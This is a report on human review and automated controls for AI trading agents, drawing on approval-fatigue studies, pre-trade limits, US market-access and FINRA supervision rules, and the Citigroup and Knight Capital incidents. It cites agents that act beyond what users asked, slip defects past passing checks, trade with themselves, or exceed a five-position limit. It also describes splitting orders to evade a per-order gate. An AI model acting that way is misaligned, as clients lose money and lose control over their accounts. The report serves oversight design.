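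The most immediate danger is that clients stop paying attention. Brokers promote autonomous trading partly as a way to avoid watching the market, yet Robinhood makes customers responsible for monitoring positions and checking that the agent works as intended. It also warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". For slow strategies, a regular check is a reasonable compromise. In the earlier example of a share that falls every day, a client who looked at the account each weekend could step in after at most five purchases, or $500, whereas one who waited for the agent to question the plan might not step in until it had spent the full $2,000.

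## How well people review what an AI proposes

A client who reviews an agent's proposed trades may approve a bad one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and discount evidence against it. The client may also refuse a good one because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on software than on human judgement even when the software does better.

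Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a short review of the field. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as submitting a sale of 100 shares, the wrong number, because the agent wrote 100. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. For example, a client might not notice that one holding has grown to 30% of the account, because the agent watching the portfolio never mentioned it.

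Algorithm aversion is harder to spot because it can look like diligence. A client who caught a bad draft order last week might reject a correct one today, or replace a sensible limit price with a guess.

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A client with 40 draft trades to review can develop it even without trusting the agent. As the session went on, the client would approve drafts faster and refuse fewer of them. Reviewing fewer drafts might reduce the fatigue, but it wouldn't help a client who believes the agent is always right.

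### Experiments with investment advice

In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026). The researchers then showed each participant an AI-suggested portfolio, randomly chosen to be aggressive or conservative, and let them revise their own. They also paid a bonus based on performance.

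About 81% of people changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the advice, going about halfway on average. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two suggested portfolios carried through to people's final choices. A short written rationale had no detectable effect.

People took more or less risk partly because of which portfolio they happened to see, but the advice didn't detectably change their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken. Some participants wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the AI's. They revised it as much as anyone else, but less of the change was toward the AI's portfolio.

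This is evidence against both blind acceptance and outright rejection, but participants had already chosen a portfolio before they saw the AI's, whereas a client reviewing a draft order often has no figure of their own to compare it with. The researchers also didn't plant any errors in the advice, so the experiment can't show how many a person would catch.

A person's involvement can make advice more persuasive. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares AI advice with advice that a banker had also handled, using a study conducted with a large German savings bank. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, reports that the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse and that customers followed it more closely because they were comforted by having a human involved. That comfort is useful when the advice is good, but it could make customers less likely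 to question a mistake the banker missed.

Algorithm aversion doesn't appear in every investment study. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no difference in preference between a human adviser and an automated one, although participants weren't investing their own money.

### What people approve when an agent asks

The best measurements of approval come from outside trading. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be easier to judge, or they may contain more to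 disagree with.

A more direct test involved 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

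Anthropic sells that automatic reviewer, so it has an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may review more carefully when their savings are at stake. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, which suggests that people who review dozens of trades in one sitting may review the later ones less well.

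People did much better in a shorter task with plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

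Their caution depended on the action. In that group, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass. A client might likewise refuse an unfamiliar options trade but approve an unnecessary purchase of a well-known share.

Errors that cause no visible failure are especially easy to miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but when the checks passed they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Selling 100 shares instead of 80 would be similarly easy to miss, because the broker would accept the order with no sign of a problem.

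Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the action's effect clear. The paper covers only reported incidents, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

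People who approve fewer individual actions may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Interrupting works better for code, which a programmer can often restore, than for a market order that fills in under a second.

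### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but approved a bad order despite many warnings. Although no AI agent was involved, the case is a well-documented example of failed human review. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

A trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

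The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, describes a pop-up that showed a trader 711 warnings at 08:56, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Of these, 65 were "hard" blocks, which the trader could not override, and the other 646 were "soft" warnings. The trader pressed a button labeled "Override soft warnings" without reading the full list.

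The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. A final confirmation box then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, almost 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's trading software began selling in small pieces and suspended many of the orders. The trader noticed an unexpected position in a separate risk system at 09:07 and cancelled what was left at 09:10. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

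The number of warnings made the important one harder to find. The warning about the whole basket should have stood out from the hundreds about individual stocks, but it couldn't show the total because data was missing. When software can't calculate an order's size, stopping the order would be safer than adding another warning.

The final box did show the total, so a single clear number wasn't enough either. The total might have worked better next to a comparison figure, such as the desk's usual trade size. Similarly, a retail order ticket could show what the client would hold after the trade next to the client's target.

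Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket, and the FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit there eleven days after the incident. A basket 50 times larger than the trader intended would still be below that limit, so stopping it would still depend on someone heeding a warning.

### What happens across 200 orders

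Suppose an agent drafts N orders and a fraction e of them are wrong. The client rejects a fraction d of the wrong orders and a fraction f of the good ones. On average, the client lets Ne(1 − d) wrong orders through to the market and blocks N(1 − e)f good ones.

If an agent drafts 200 orders with an error rate of 2%, four of the drafts are bad. A client who catches half of them lets two through. If the client also refuses 5% of the 196 good drafts, about ten trades that should have gone ahead are blocked. The table shows the results at other detection rates, including two from Anthropic's experiment (13.6% overall and 5% late in a session).

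| Detection rate (d) | Bad orders executed | Good orders refused | Share of refusals that were right | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 9.8 | 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 9.8 | 17% | 5 |
| 13.6% | 3.5 | 9.8 | 5% | 18 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 9.8 | 2% | 49 |

The last column shows how many times more costly a bad trade must be than a missed good one for the review to be worthwhile, even if the client's time is free. This ratio is (1 − e)f / (ed). At a detection rate of 50%, a bad trade must cost about five times as much as wrongly refusing a good one, which is plausible if the bad trade is an oversized options bet and the good one is a routine rebalancing that the client can approve tomorrow.

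In the bottom row, the client refuses 5% of both good and bad orders, so their review works no better than refusing 5% of orders without reading them.

Most refusals by even a fairly good reviewer are mistaken, because bad drafts are so rare. At a detection rate of 50%, only about one refusal in six is correct. A client who keeps finding that the agent was right may start to approve drafts more readily, which would lower the detection rate.

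The number of orders to review depends heavily on the model. In one round of Alpha Arena, a contest between AI traders, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Each round lasted two weeks, so a client approving Qwen's trades would have faced about 140 each trading day. If 2% of the trades were bad and the client caught half of those, about 14 bad trades would have gone through with Qwen and fewer than two with Grok. HKU found a similar spread in live markets, from about 200 trades for one model to more than 1,000 for three others.

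### Position sizes of 7 to 12 times capital

The table counts a $200 mistake and a $20,000 mistake equally, but the size of a trade can matter more than anything else about it. In August 2026, Hong cited Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), in which AI traders took average stock positions of 7 to 12 times their capital.

Elm, an investment firm, had Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each play a trading game ten times, starting with an imaginary $1 million. For each of 15 historical days, the model read the next day's Wall Street Journal front page, with any mention of market moves removed. It then bet on whether US shares and government bonds would rise or fall. Elm told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with all their financial wealth at stake.

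Average stock bets ranged from 6.9 times capital for ChatGPT to 11.9 times for Grok. Claude's averaged 10.8 times, so a 5% market move against it would lose 54% of the capital. US shares have moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000.

The rules of Elm Wealth's *Crystal Ball Trading Challenge* allow positions of up to 50 times capital, far more than an ordinary share account allows. The results also changed with the model and the instructions. A stronger version of Claude averaged 5.2 times capital on shares, while a stronger Gemini went up to 14.6. After Elm told the models to read its book on position sizing, their average positions in shares fell to between 1.1 and 3.3 times capital. A client who states a maximum position in the mandate may therefore get more sensible drafts, but only a limit in the broker's software can guarantee that trades stay within that maximum.

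A human reviewer might not have objected to the larger bets. People playing alone on Elm's website took positions averaging 25 times their capital, counting shares and bonds together, and those playing against the AIs averaged 30 times. The money was imaginary, which probably made them bolder. But in an earlier version where each player had $50 of real money at stake, about a sixth of 120 finance-trained players still lost everything.

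A client could spot a single bet of ten times their capital if the ticket showed the order's value next to the account's. Reviewing one order at a time works less well when the danger comes from several orders together. Claude's average bond bet was 7.8 times capital, on top of 10.8 times for shares, and two separate tickets would not show the total of 18.6 times.

Repeated bets can also lose money even when each one has a positive expected return. The stronger Gemini model gained an average of 8.3% per round, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Elm estimates compound growth by subtracting half the variance from the average return, which gives 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% per round. Over 15 rounds, a typical player would lose about 60% of the starting money. A client who approved each bet because its expected return was positive would probably still lose a lot of money.

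Elm closed every position after one day, so its study doesn't show how risk builds up when a client keeps what the agent buys. Suppose a client has $20,000 in an account that allows borrowing, and over a month the agent drafts ten purchases of $4,000 each, all in chip companies. Each looks moderate at 20% of the client's money, but together they come to $40,000, twice what the client has. If chip shares then fall by 25%, the client loses $10,000, or half the account, although someone reviewing any one ticket alone would have expected such a fall to lose only $1,000.

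None of those ten orders has to contain an error, so even a client who catches every error might approve them all. To see the problem, the client would have to add up the existing holdings and notice that they are likely to fall together.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

The most obvious way to reduce fatigue is to ask the client to review fewer orders. Suppose the 40 largest of 200 orders account for 80% of the money traded, and errors are equally likely in large and small orders. A client who reads only those 40 and catches 80% of their errors protects 64% of the money in bad orders, far more than one who skims all 200 and catches 13.6% of the errors. But ten $4,000 purchases of chip shares could each fall below the threshold for review, so a rule based on order size has to add related orders together.

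Yan tested selective review outside trading. For one group, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven actions, compared with 59.6% for those who reviewed all 18. The groups were small, but the results showed no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

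A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. These participants mostly told the system to ask them each time, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. A trading client who sets a rule such as "ask me about anything over $1,000" could make the same mistake by relying on the rule for protection and then approving the trades it flags.

Software could do the first review instead. In an early test on real programming work, Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond the user's wishes and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would let through fewer than one of the four bad orders in the example, on average, and block fewer than one good order. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Trading may be harder to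 review because vague requests such as "trim my largest holding" make that mistake easy.

Showing an order's effect on the whole portfolio would address the build-up of risk more directly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this idea. It asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an office agent. In one example, the agent asked to email a file to an approved auditor. The request looked harmless, but the agent had built the file from data the user had said not to share.

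Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. They approved 24.2% when the screen arranged the same facts around a statement of the combined effect. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, but the improvement over an ordinary prompt was large.

Reviewers took longer to read the better screen and refused more harmless requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. At these rates, reviewers of the 200 orders would approve about one bad trade instead of two, but refuse 28 good trades instead of 16. At the median time per decision, reviewing all 200 would take about an hour and 50 minutes instead of 54 minutes. Hossain and colleagues did not test trades. At Citigroup, a trader clicked through a screen that showed the total. A portfolio display would probably work best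 if it appeared only when an order pushed the client past a limit they had set.

The evidence for forced delays is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on bad AI advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a way to reduce automation bias. A countdown before the submit button becomes active may not have this effect, because the client can just wait. Asking the client to enter the number of shares they expect to sell would be closer to what researchers tested. A client who had worked out 80 shares would notice a draft order for 100. But the client would have to do some of the work they wanted the agent to do, and the market may move in the meantime.

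A broker could also plant test errors, which are fake drafts that its system cannot execute, then tell clients whether they caught them. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can measure attention, but it didn't test whether people become more careful after learning that they missed one. Measuring a client's detection rate also takes many tests. If a client catches five of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. With only four real errors in 200 orders, even ten planted errors would outnumber the real ones.

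## Automatic limits and emergency stops

A broker's automated pre-trade controls check the two-hundredth order of the day as thoroughly as the first. But they only compare each order with numbers and lists that someone chose in advance, so what they miss depends on those choices.

### What each check catches and misses

The table shows who typically controls each check, though the details vary by broker.

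| Check | Who sets it | Who can override it | An agent error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size or value of an order | The broker; the client may choose a lower limit | The broker's staff, or the client for their own limit | Ten purchases of $4,000, each under a $5,000 limit |
| Price collar, a band around the market price | The broker or the trading venue | Whoever set it | A sell limit of $47 on a $50 share, if the collar allows 10% |
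| Credit limit | The broker | The broker | A bad trade that the client can afford |
| Permitted symbols and products | The broker; the client may choose a shorter list | The broker's staff, or the client for their own list | The wrong company from the permitted list |
| Maximum order rate | The broker | The broker | One large mistake, or a small one repeated slowly |
| Duplicate-order check | The broker | The broker, or the client if the broker lets them confirm a repeat | A repeat order for a slightly different quantity |

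A size limit should cap both the number of shares and the dollar value of an order. A cap of 1,000 shares allows a $5,000 purchase of a $5 stock, but also a $500,000 purchase of a $500 stock. Price collars work better for limit orders than for market orders, which have no price to check unless the broker first converts them into limit orders.

Duplicate checks are especially useful with agents because an agent may treat an order as failed and send it again if the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If an agent resent an order for 50 shares, a check for identical orders within a minute would catch the repeat, but not if the agent recalculated and asked for 49 shares the second time. The check would also miss the agent in the earlier example that buys $100 of a falling share every hour. A longer window would catch those purchases, but it would also block them for clients who want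 them.

A client who sets a limit can usually remove it, perhaps just when the agent has argued persuasively for a larger trade. A limit stored on the client's computer may be even weaker, since an agent with access to the files there might be able to change it. Interactive Brokers sets the product restrictions on its AI Partition rather than leaving them to the client. It also accepts only four order types from an autonomous agent: market, limit, stop and stop-limit (a stop order that becomes a limit order when it triggers).

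### The US Market Access Rule

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue for matching orders), and brokers that let customers trade through that access.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers' controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period. They must block trades in securities the customer may not trade, keep unauthorised people off the trading systems, and send surveillance staff an immediate report of each execution. The broker must review the controls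 at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The rule places these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker that provides market access can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. That broker may use another company's software if the company is independent of the customer and the broker alone controls the settings. It may also assign some regulatory checks by contract to another registered broker that knows the customer better, but it must keep control of the financial limits and remains responsible for all the checks. A spending limit in an AI agent's prompt may help the client, but it can't replace the broker's own limits.

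The rule applies whether a person or an agent wrote the order because the duty comes from the broker's connection to the market. SEC staff say the controls must cover all orders, including those a computer generates from "a pre-programmed set of instructions". That 2014 phrase describes a language model poorly, but "all orders" includes the orders one generates. The guidance also requires automated controls whenever an electronic system helps execute the trade, so a client's approval on a phone can't replace them.

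The rule gives some retail clients only limited protection. It doesn't apply to a broker that sends its orders to market solely through another broker. The second broker must set a credit limit for the first, but not for each of the first broker's customers, although it can ask for assurances that the first broker has its own limits. The rule also excludes futures contracts, one of the products Robinhood said it planned to open to agents.

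Its financial limits mainly protect the broker and the wider market. An agent that spends $5,000 of a client's own cash on a bad investment creates little financial risk for the broker, so an adequate credit limit could let it spend the full amount.

Rule 15c3-5 may soon change slightly. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported in June that the SEC had proposed repealing Rule 611, which restricts trades at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. The proposal includes "conforming amendments" to several rules that refer to Rule 611, including Rule 15c3-5. This suggests that cross-references would change but the main controls would stay in place.

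### What limits prevented in a simulated market

A limit that blocks bad orders may block good ones too. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, measured both effects with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran 1,680 sessions of simulated trading, each covering 12 minutes of simulated time.

Once a minute, the model received the waiting buy and sell orders, its own trades and the reason for any rejection, then chose its next action. In some sessions it had to buy 40 lots, or units, of a security cheaply. In others it had to make a market, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time to try to earn the difference between the two prices.

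The researchers compared sessions with and without pre-trade controls, which they called "gates". The basic gate rejected orders that were too large, that spread the agent's offers across a third price level, or that would have traded against the agent's own waiting orders. A stricter gate also capped the total quantity the agent could have waiting on each side of the market. Every session had an overall limit on the agent's position, even with the gates off.

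On the buying task, neither model set off an alert for improper trading, with or without gates. The stricter gate made Haiku complete 5 percentage points less of its order, and Haiku was completing only about 60% on average.

Market making caused more problems. With no gate and no special warning, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, and Haiku did so in 2 of 120. Self-trading can give other investors a false impression of demand. The gates prevented all self-trading, but the stricter one also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders that gate rejected, 63 broke the rule on price levels, and only 16 would have been self-trades.

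A one-sentence reminder about conduct was a less reliable safeguard. It cut Sonnet's self-trading from 10 sessions to 2, but it had no detectable benefit for Haiku, which rarely traded with itself anyway and completed fewer trades with the reminder.

Nandi and colleagues also showed how to get around a limit on individual orders. Their program placed six orders of 10 lots at the same price, because a single order for 60 would have been too large. The basic gate let all six through in each of 40 runs, and the program made as much money as it did with no gate. The cap on the total turned that profit into a loss. The sizes of the gain and loss depend on how the researchers programmed prices to respond to waiting orders, but splitting an order gets around the individual limit regardless.

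Their work also gives a reason to be suspicious of a broker that reports no alerts. If a gate caps an agent's waiting orders at m times the normal quantity in the market, and an alarm goes off at k times, the alarm can never sound when m is smaller than k. With a normal quantity of 100 shares, a cap of twice that stops the agent at 200, so an alarm set at 300 stays silent whether or not it works.

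A more sensitive alarm produces false positives. The researchers trained a detector that caught all 2,400 test sessions of strategies designed to evade their original rules, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker.

Few retail clients make markets, so the buying task is closer to what they would ask of an agent. The experiment covered only one security, two models from one company and one wording of each prompt. It shows that the same limits can affect two models differently, but the 15% cost may not apply to an ordinary account.

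### Six months of stops and position limits

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines four agents built by the researchers' own company, Hygentra, which sells AI trading software. The agents closed 2,627 positions between 12 February and 27 August 2026, nearly all in cryptocurrencies. Of these, 2,144 were simulated against live prices. The other 483 (18.4%) involved real orders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid from 21 July onwards.

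The models chose what to trade, the direction, the stop and the profit target, and separate software opened and closed the positions. If a position had a 1% stop and lost 1.2%, the researchers counted the extra 0.2 points as a loss outside the stop. By that measure, 97.5% of the total amount lost was within the stops, and the typical losing trade closed at its stop. But most of these stops were simulated, and a real stop can fill at a much worse price when the market moves suddenly.

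Each agent also had a limit of five open positions, which held in 23 of 24 runs. In the remaining run, an agent reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days. The study lists the limit among the rules in the agent's prompt. A working check in the trading software would have refused the sixth position. The agent was the most profitable of the four, so a client who looked only at returns would have had no reason to investigate.

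The study had no planned comparison group without controls, but a configuration change during a software migration accidentally created a brief one. From 13 to 25 August, the change kept the system from executing stops and profit targets. Thirty positions closed by other means in that period, and they happened to do well. Excluding them lowers one agent's summed trade returns from +37.0 to +29.6 percentage points and another's from +9.9 to −4.7.

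Thirty trades in an unusual fortnight, when bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two separate days, are not evidence against using stops. The failure is more worrying than the returns, because a stop that exists only in the agent company's software protects the client only while that software is working. A stop order already at the broker can trigger even if the software fails.

Even stops that work perfectly may not make a losing strategy profitable. When Naja and colleagues recalculated the results as if no loss had gone past its stop, the losing agent's average return improved from −0.043% to −0.023% per trade but was still negative. They couldn't calculate the results for a whole account because about 89% of the records didn't include position size.

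### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. This is the best-known failure of automatic trading controls, though it involved no AI. Knight's trading, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of the volume in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the mistake led to the loss.

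Knight was updating its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. The router ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was full, and it never retested the function.

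The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of this kind.

When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it could not detect that the orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares.

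Knight's price collar blocked limit prices more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't apply to orders received before the opening, which included all 212 orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

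Knight also had no procedure for shutting the router down. Its engineers tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC found that a second technician's check of the update could have prevented the incident. Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send bad orders. In March 2012, its chief executive signed the certificate required under the Market Access Rule, but because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

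### How much an agent can trade before someone stops it

The amount a faulty system trades before a halt is roughly E = r × s × t, where r is the number of orders per minute, s is their average value and t is the time in minutes between the first bad order and the halt. The formula assumes that every order fills and that later trades don't cancel out earlier ones.

Knight's individual trades were small, averaging about 99 shares, so a typical one would have been within the 1,000-share limit on Webull's local server. The damage came from the rate of about 89,000 trades a minute and the 45 minutes it took to stop them. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion, an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic halt linked to the account's $2 million limit would have triggered in about a second.

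A retail agent trades far more slowly, but the person watching it also takes longer to react. Suppose a client has $10,000 in a cash-only agent account. A fault makes the agent buy $500 of the same share twice a minute, and the client notices after 15 minutes. The formula gives 2 × $500 × 15, or $15,000, but the account runs out of cash after ten minutes. The table shows how one extra safeguard would change the outcome.

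| Extra safeguard | Shares bought before the halt |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| Orders of no more than $250 | $7,500 |
| Client reacts within 3 minutes | $3,000 |
| Daily limit of $2,000 across all orders | $2,000 |
| No more than one order every 5 minutes | $1,500 |

The rate limit works best here, but only because the client is paying attention. If the client is on a five-hour flight, an agent that buys every five minutes will spend all $10,000 in 100 minutes. The daily limit caps that day's spending at $2,000, however long the client is away. If the share then falls by 10%, the client loses $200 instead of $1,000.

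### Stopping an agent and dealing with what it leaves behind

To stop an agent, someone has to detect the problem, decide to act, halt new orders, cancel open ones and deal with any remaining positions. A kill switch halts an automated trading system and, depending on its design, cancels its open orders. European rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have one. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't use the term, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

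Clients are largely responsible for detecting problems. Robinhood states that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents its customers connect. A client can make it easier to decide when to stop an agent by choosing a trigger in advance, such as three unexpected trades in an hour or a 5% fall in the account's value. Without a trigger, it's tempting to wait for the next trade in case it clarifies why the agent made the last one.

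Halting new orders is usually quick. When Robinhood launched its agent accounts in May 2026, it promised customers that they could "instantly disable" their agents, and Finder describes a one-tap disconnect. Interactive Brokers clients can revoke access on the Manage Third-Party Consents page of the broker's online portal.

At Interactive Brokers, disconnecting an agent doesn't automatically cancel its open orders. Under a similar term in Robinhood's agreement for employees testing its built-in agent, the tester remains bound by any order Robinhood has received, and Robinhood has "no obligation" to undo it.

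Those open orders can matter as much as the completed trades. Suppose a faulty agent has placed 20 limit orders, each to buy $500 of a stock, at gradually lower prices. When the client disconnects it, 12 have filled, leaving $6,000 in completed purchases and $4,000 in open orders. If the price then drops, the other eight may fill too, bringing the client's total purchases to $10,000. The client could have avoided the last $4,000 by canceling the open orders when disconnecting the agent.

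The client should normally disconnect the agent first and then cancel its orders by hand, because an agent that still has access might replace them. Robinhood gives outside agents a tool for cancelling share orders, but a malfunctioning agent may not use it properly, and a disconnected one can't use it at all. The client should also check the open orders before cancelling them all, because some may be protective stops on shares the client wants to keep.

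The remaining positions need a separate decision. Selling at once ends the risk but may lock in a loss, while waiting leaves the client with an investment they never chose. If the agent sold options, the client may also have obligations that last until those options expire.

Disconnecting an agent also ends any useful work it was doing. Because protective stops in Interactive Brokers' AI Partition last only a day, a client who disconnects the agent on Monday afternoon and keeps the shares will have no stop on Tuesday morning unless they enter one themselves.

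## Supervision by the firm's own staff

A client can disconnect an agent, and the broker's software can block an order, but US rules also make named people at the broker responsible for supervising its business. These people rarely see a retail order before it trades. They mostly set limits, investigate alerts and review a selection of trades afterwards.

### Who does what

The table shows a typical division of work, though one person at a small broker may do several of these jobs. It separates agents that clients connect from those the firm runs for its own trading desk.

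| Person | Main job | What reaches them from a client's agent | What reaches them from the firm's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Handles orders and the firm's own positions | Usually nothing, except perhaps an order too large for the software to route | A draft order to approve, change or reject |
| Principal | Supervises a line of business and reviews its transactions | Reports of unusual orders, and client complaints | A record of what the trader approved or overrode |
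| Risk officer | Sets limits and watches the firm's total exposure | An alert that an account is close to a limit | An alert that the desk is close to a limit |
| Compliance officer | Maintains procedures and looks into suspicious trades | A surveillance alert about a pattern of trading | A surveillance alert, or a question about whether the desk may use the agent |
| Model owner | Answers for a model's testing, changes and shutdown | Usually nothing, because the client chose the model | Error reports and notices of model updates |

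Suppose a client's AI agent places and cancels 40 small orders in a thinly traded share within ten minutes. No single order breaks a limit, but the broker's surveillance software flags the pattern because manipulators sometimes use fake orders to move a price. A compliance officer gets the alert, reviews the account's history and tells the principal in charge of retail trading, who can restrict the account. The risk officer checks whether other accounts are behaving the same way, which could happen if many clients use the same AI model.

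The staff's options then depend on whose agent it is. If it is built into Robinhood, someone at the firm can change its instructions or move it to another model. If the client connected Claude or ChatGPT, the broker has no model owner to call, so its staff can cut off the agent's access or contact the client but can't fix the agent itself.

### What the rules require in writing

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight. Its main supervision rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires every firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must put its procedures in writing, keep them up to date and enforce them.

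The firm must designate a principal to supervise each type of business that requires registration as a broker, and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. It must also keep a record for at least three years of who its supervisors were and when they served. In a 2022 notice, FINRA explained that a chief compliance officer is responsible for failures under Rule 3110 only if the firm has given that person supervisory duties.

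The procedures must provide for a principal to review all of the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. Examining every transaction in detail would be impossible at a large online broker, but supplementary paragraph .05 doesn't require this if the firm uses a risk-based system that directs principals to the areas with the greatest risk of violations. The firm therefore has to decide which of its agents' orders a person will read.

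Supervisors may not supervise their own work, and they may not report to the people they supervise or have their pay set by them. A trader who approves an agent's drafts therefore can't also be the principal who reviews those approvals, unless the firm is too small to separate the jobs and documents why. FINRA wrote this restriction for people, and it doesn't expressly stop a firm from using the same AI model to write and check orders. But the reason for the restriction applies there too, since the model may repeat its own mistake when checking an order.

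The rule requires firms to supervise their "associated persons", broadly the people who work for or control the firm. That excludes clients and outside agents, such as a client's copy of Claude. But an order from such an agent is still one of the firm's transactions, so it falls under the principal's review. The firm must also examine customer accounts periodically for irregularities. The broker therefore has to supervise its business of accepting agents' orders, though it doesn't have to supervise the agent as it would an employee.

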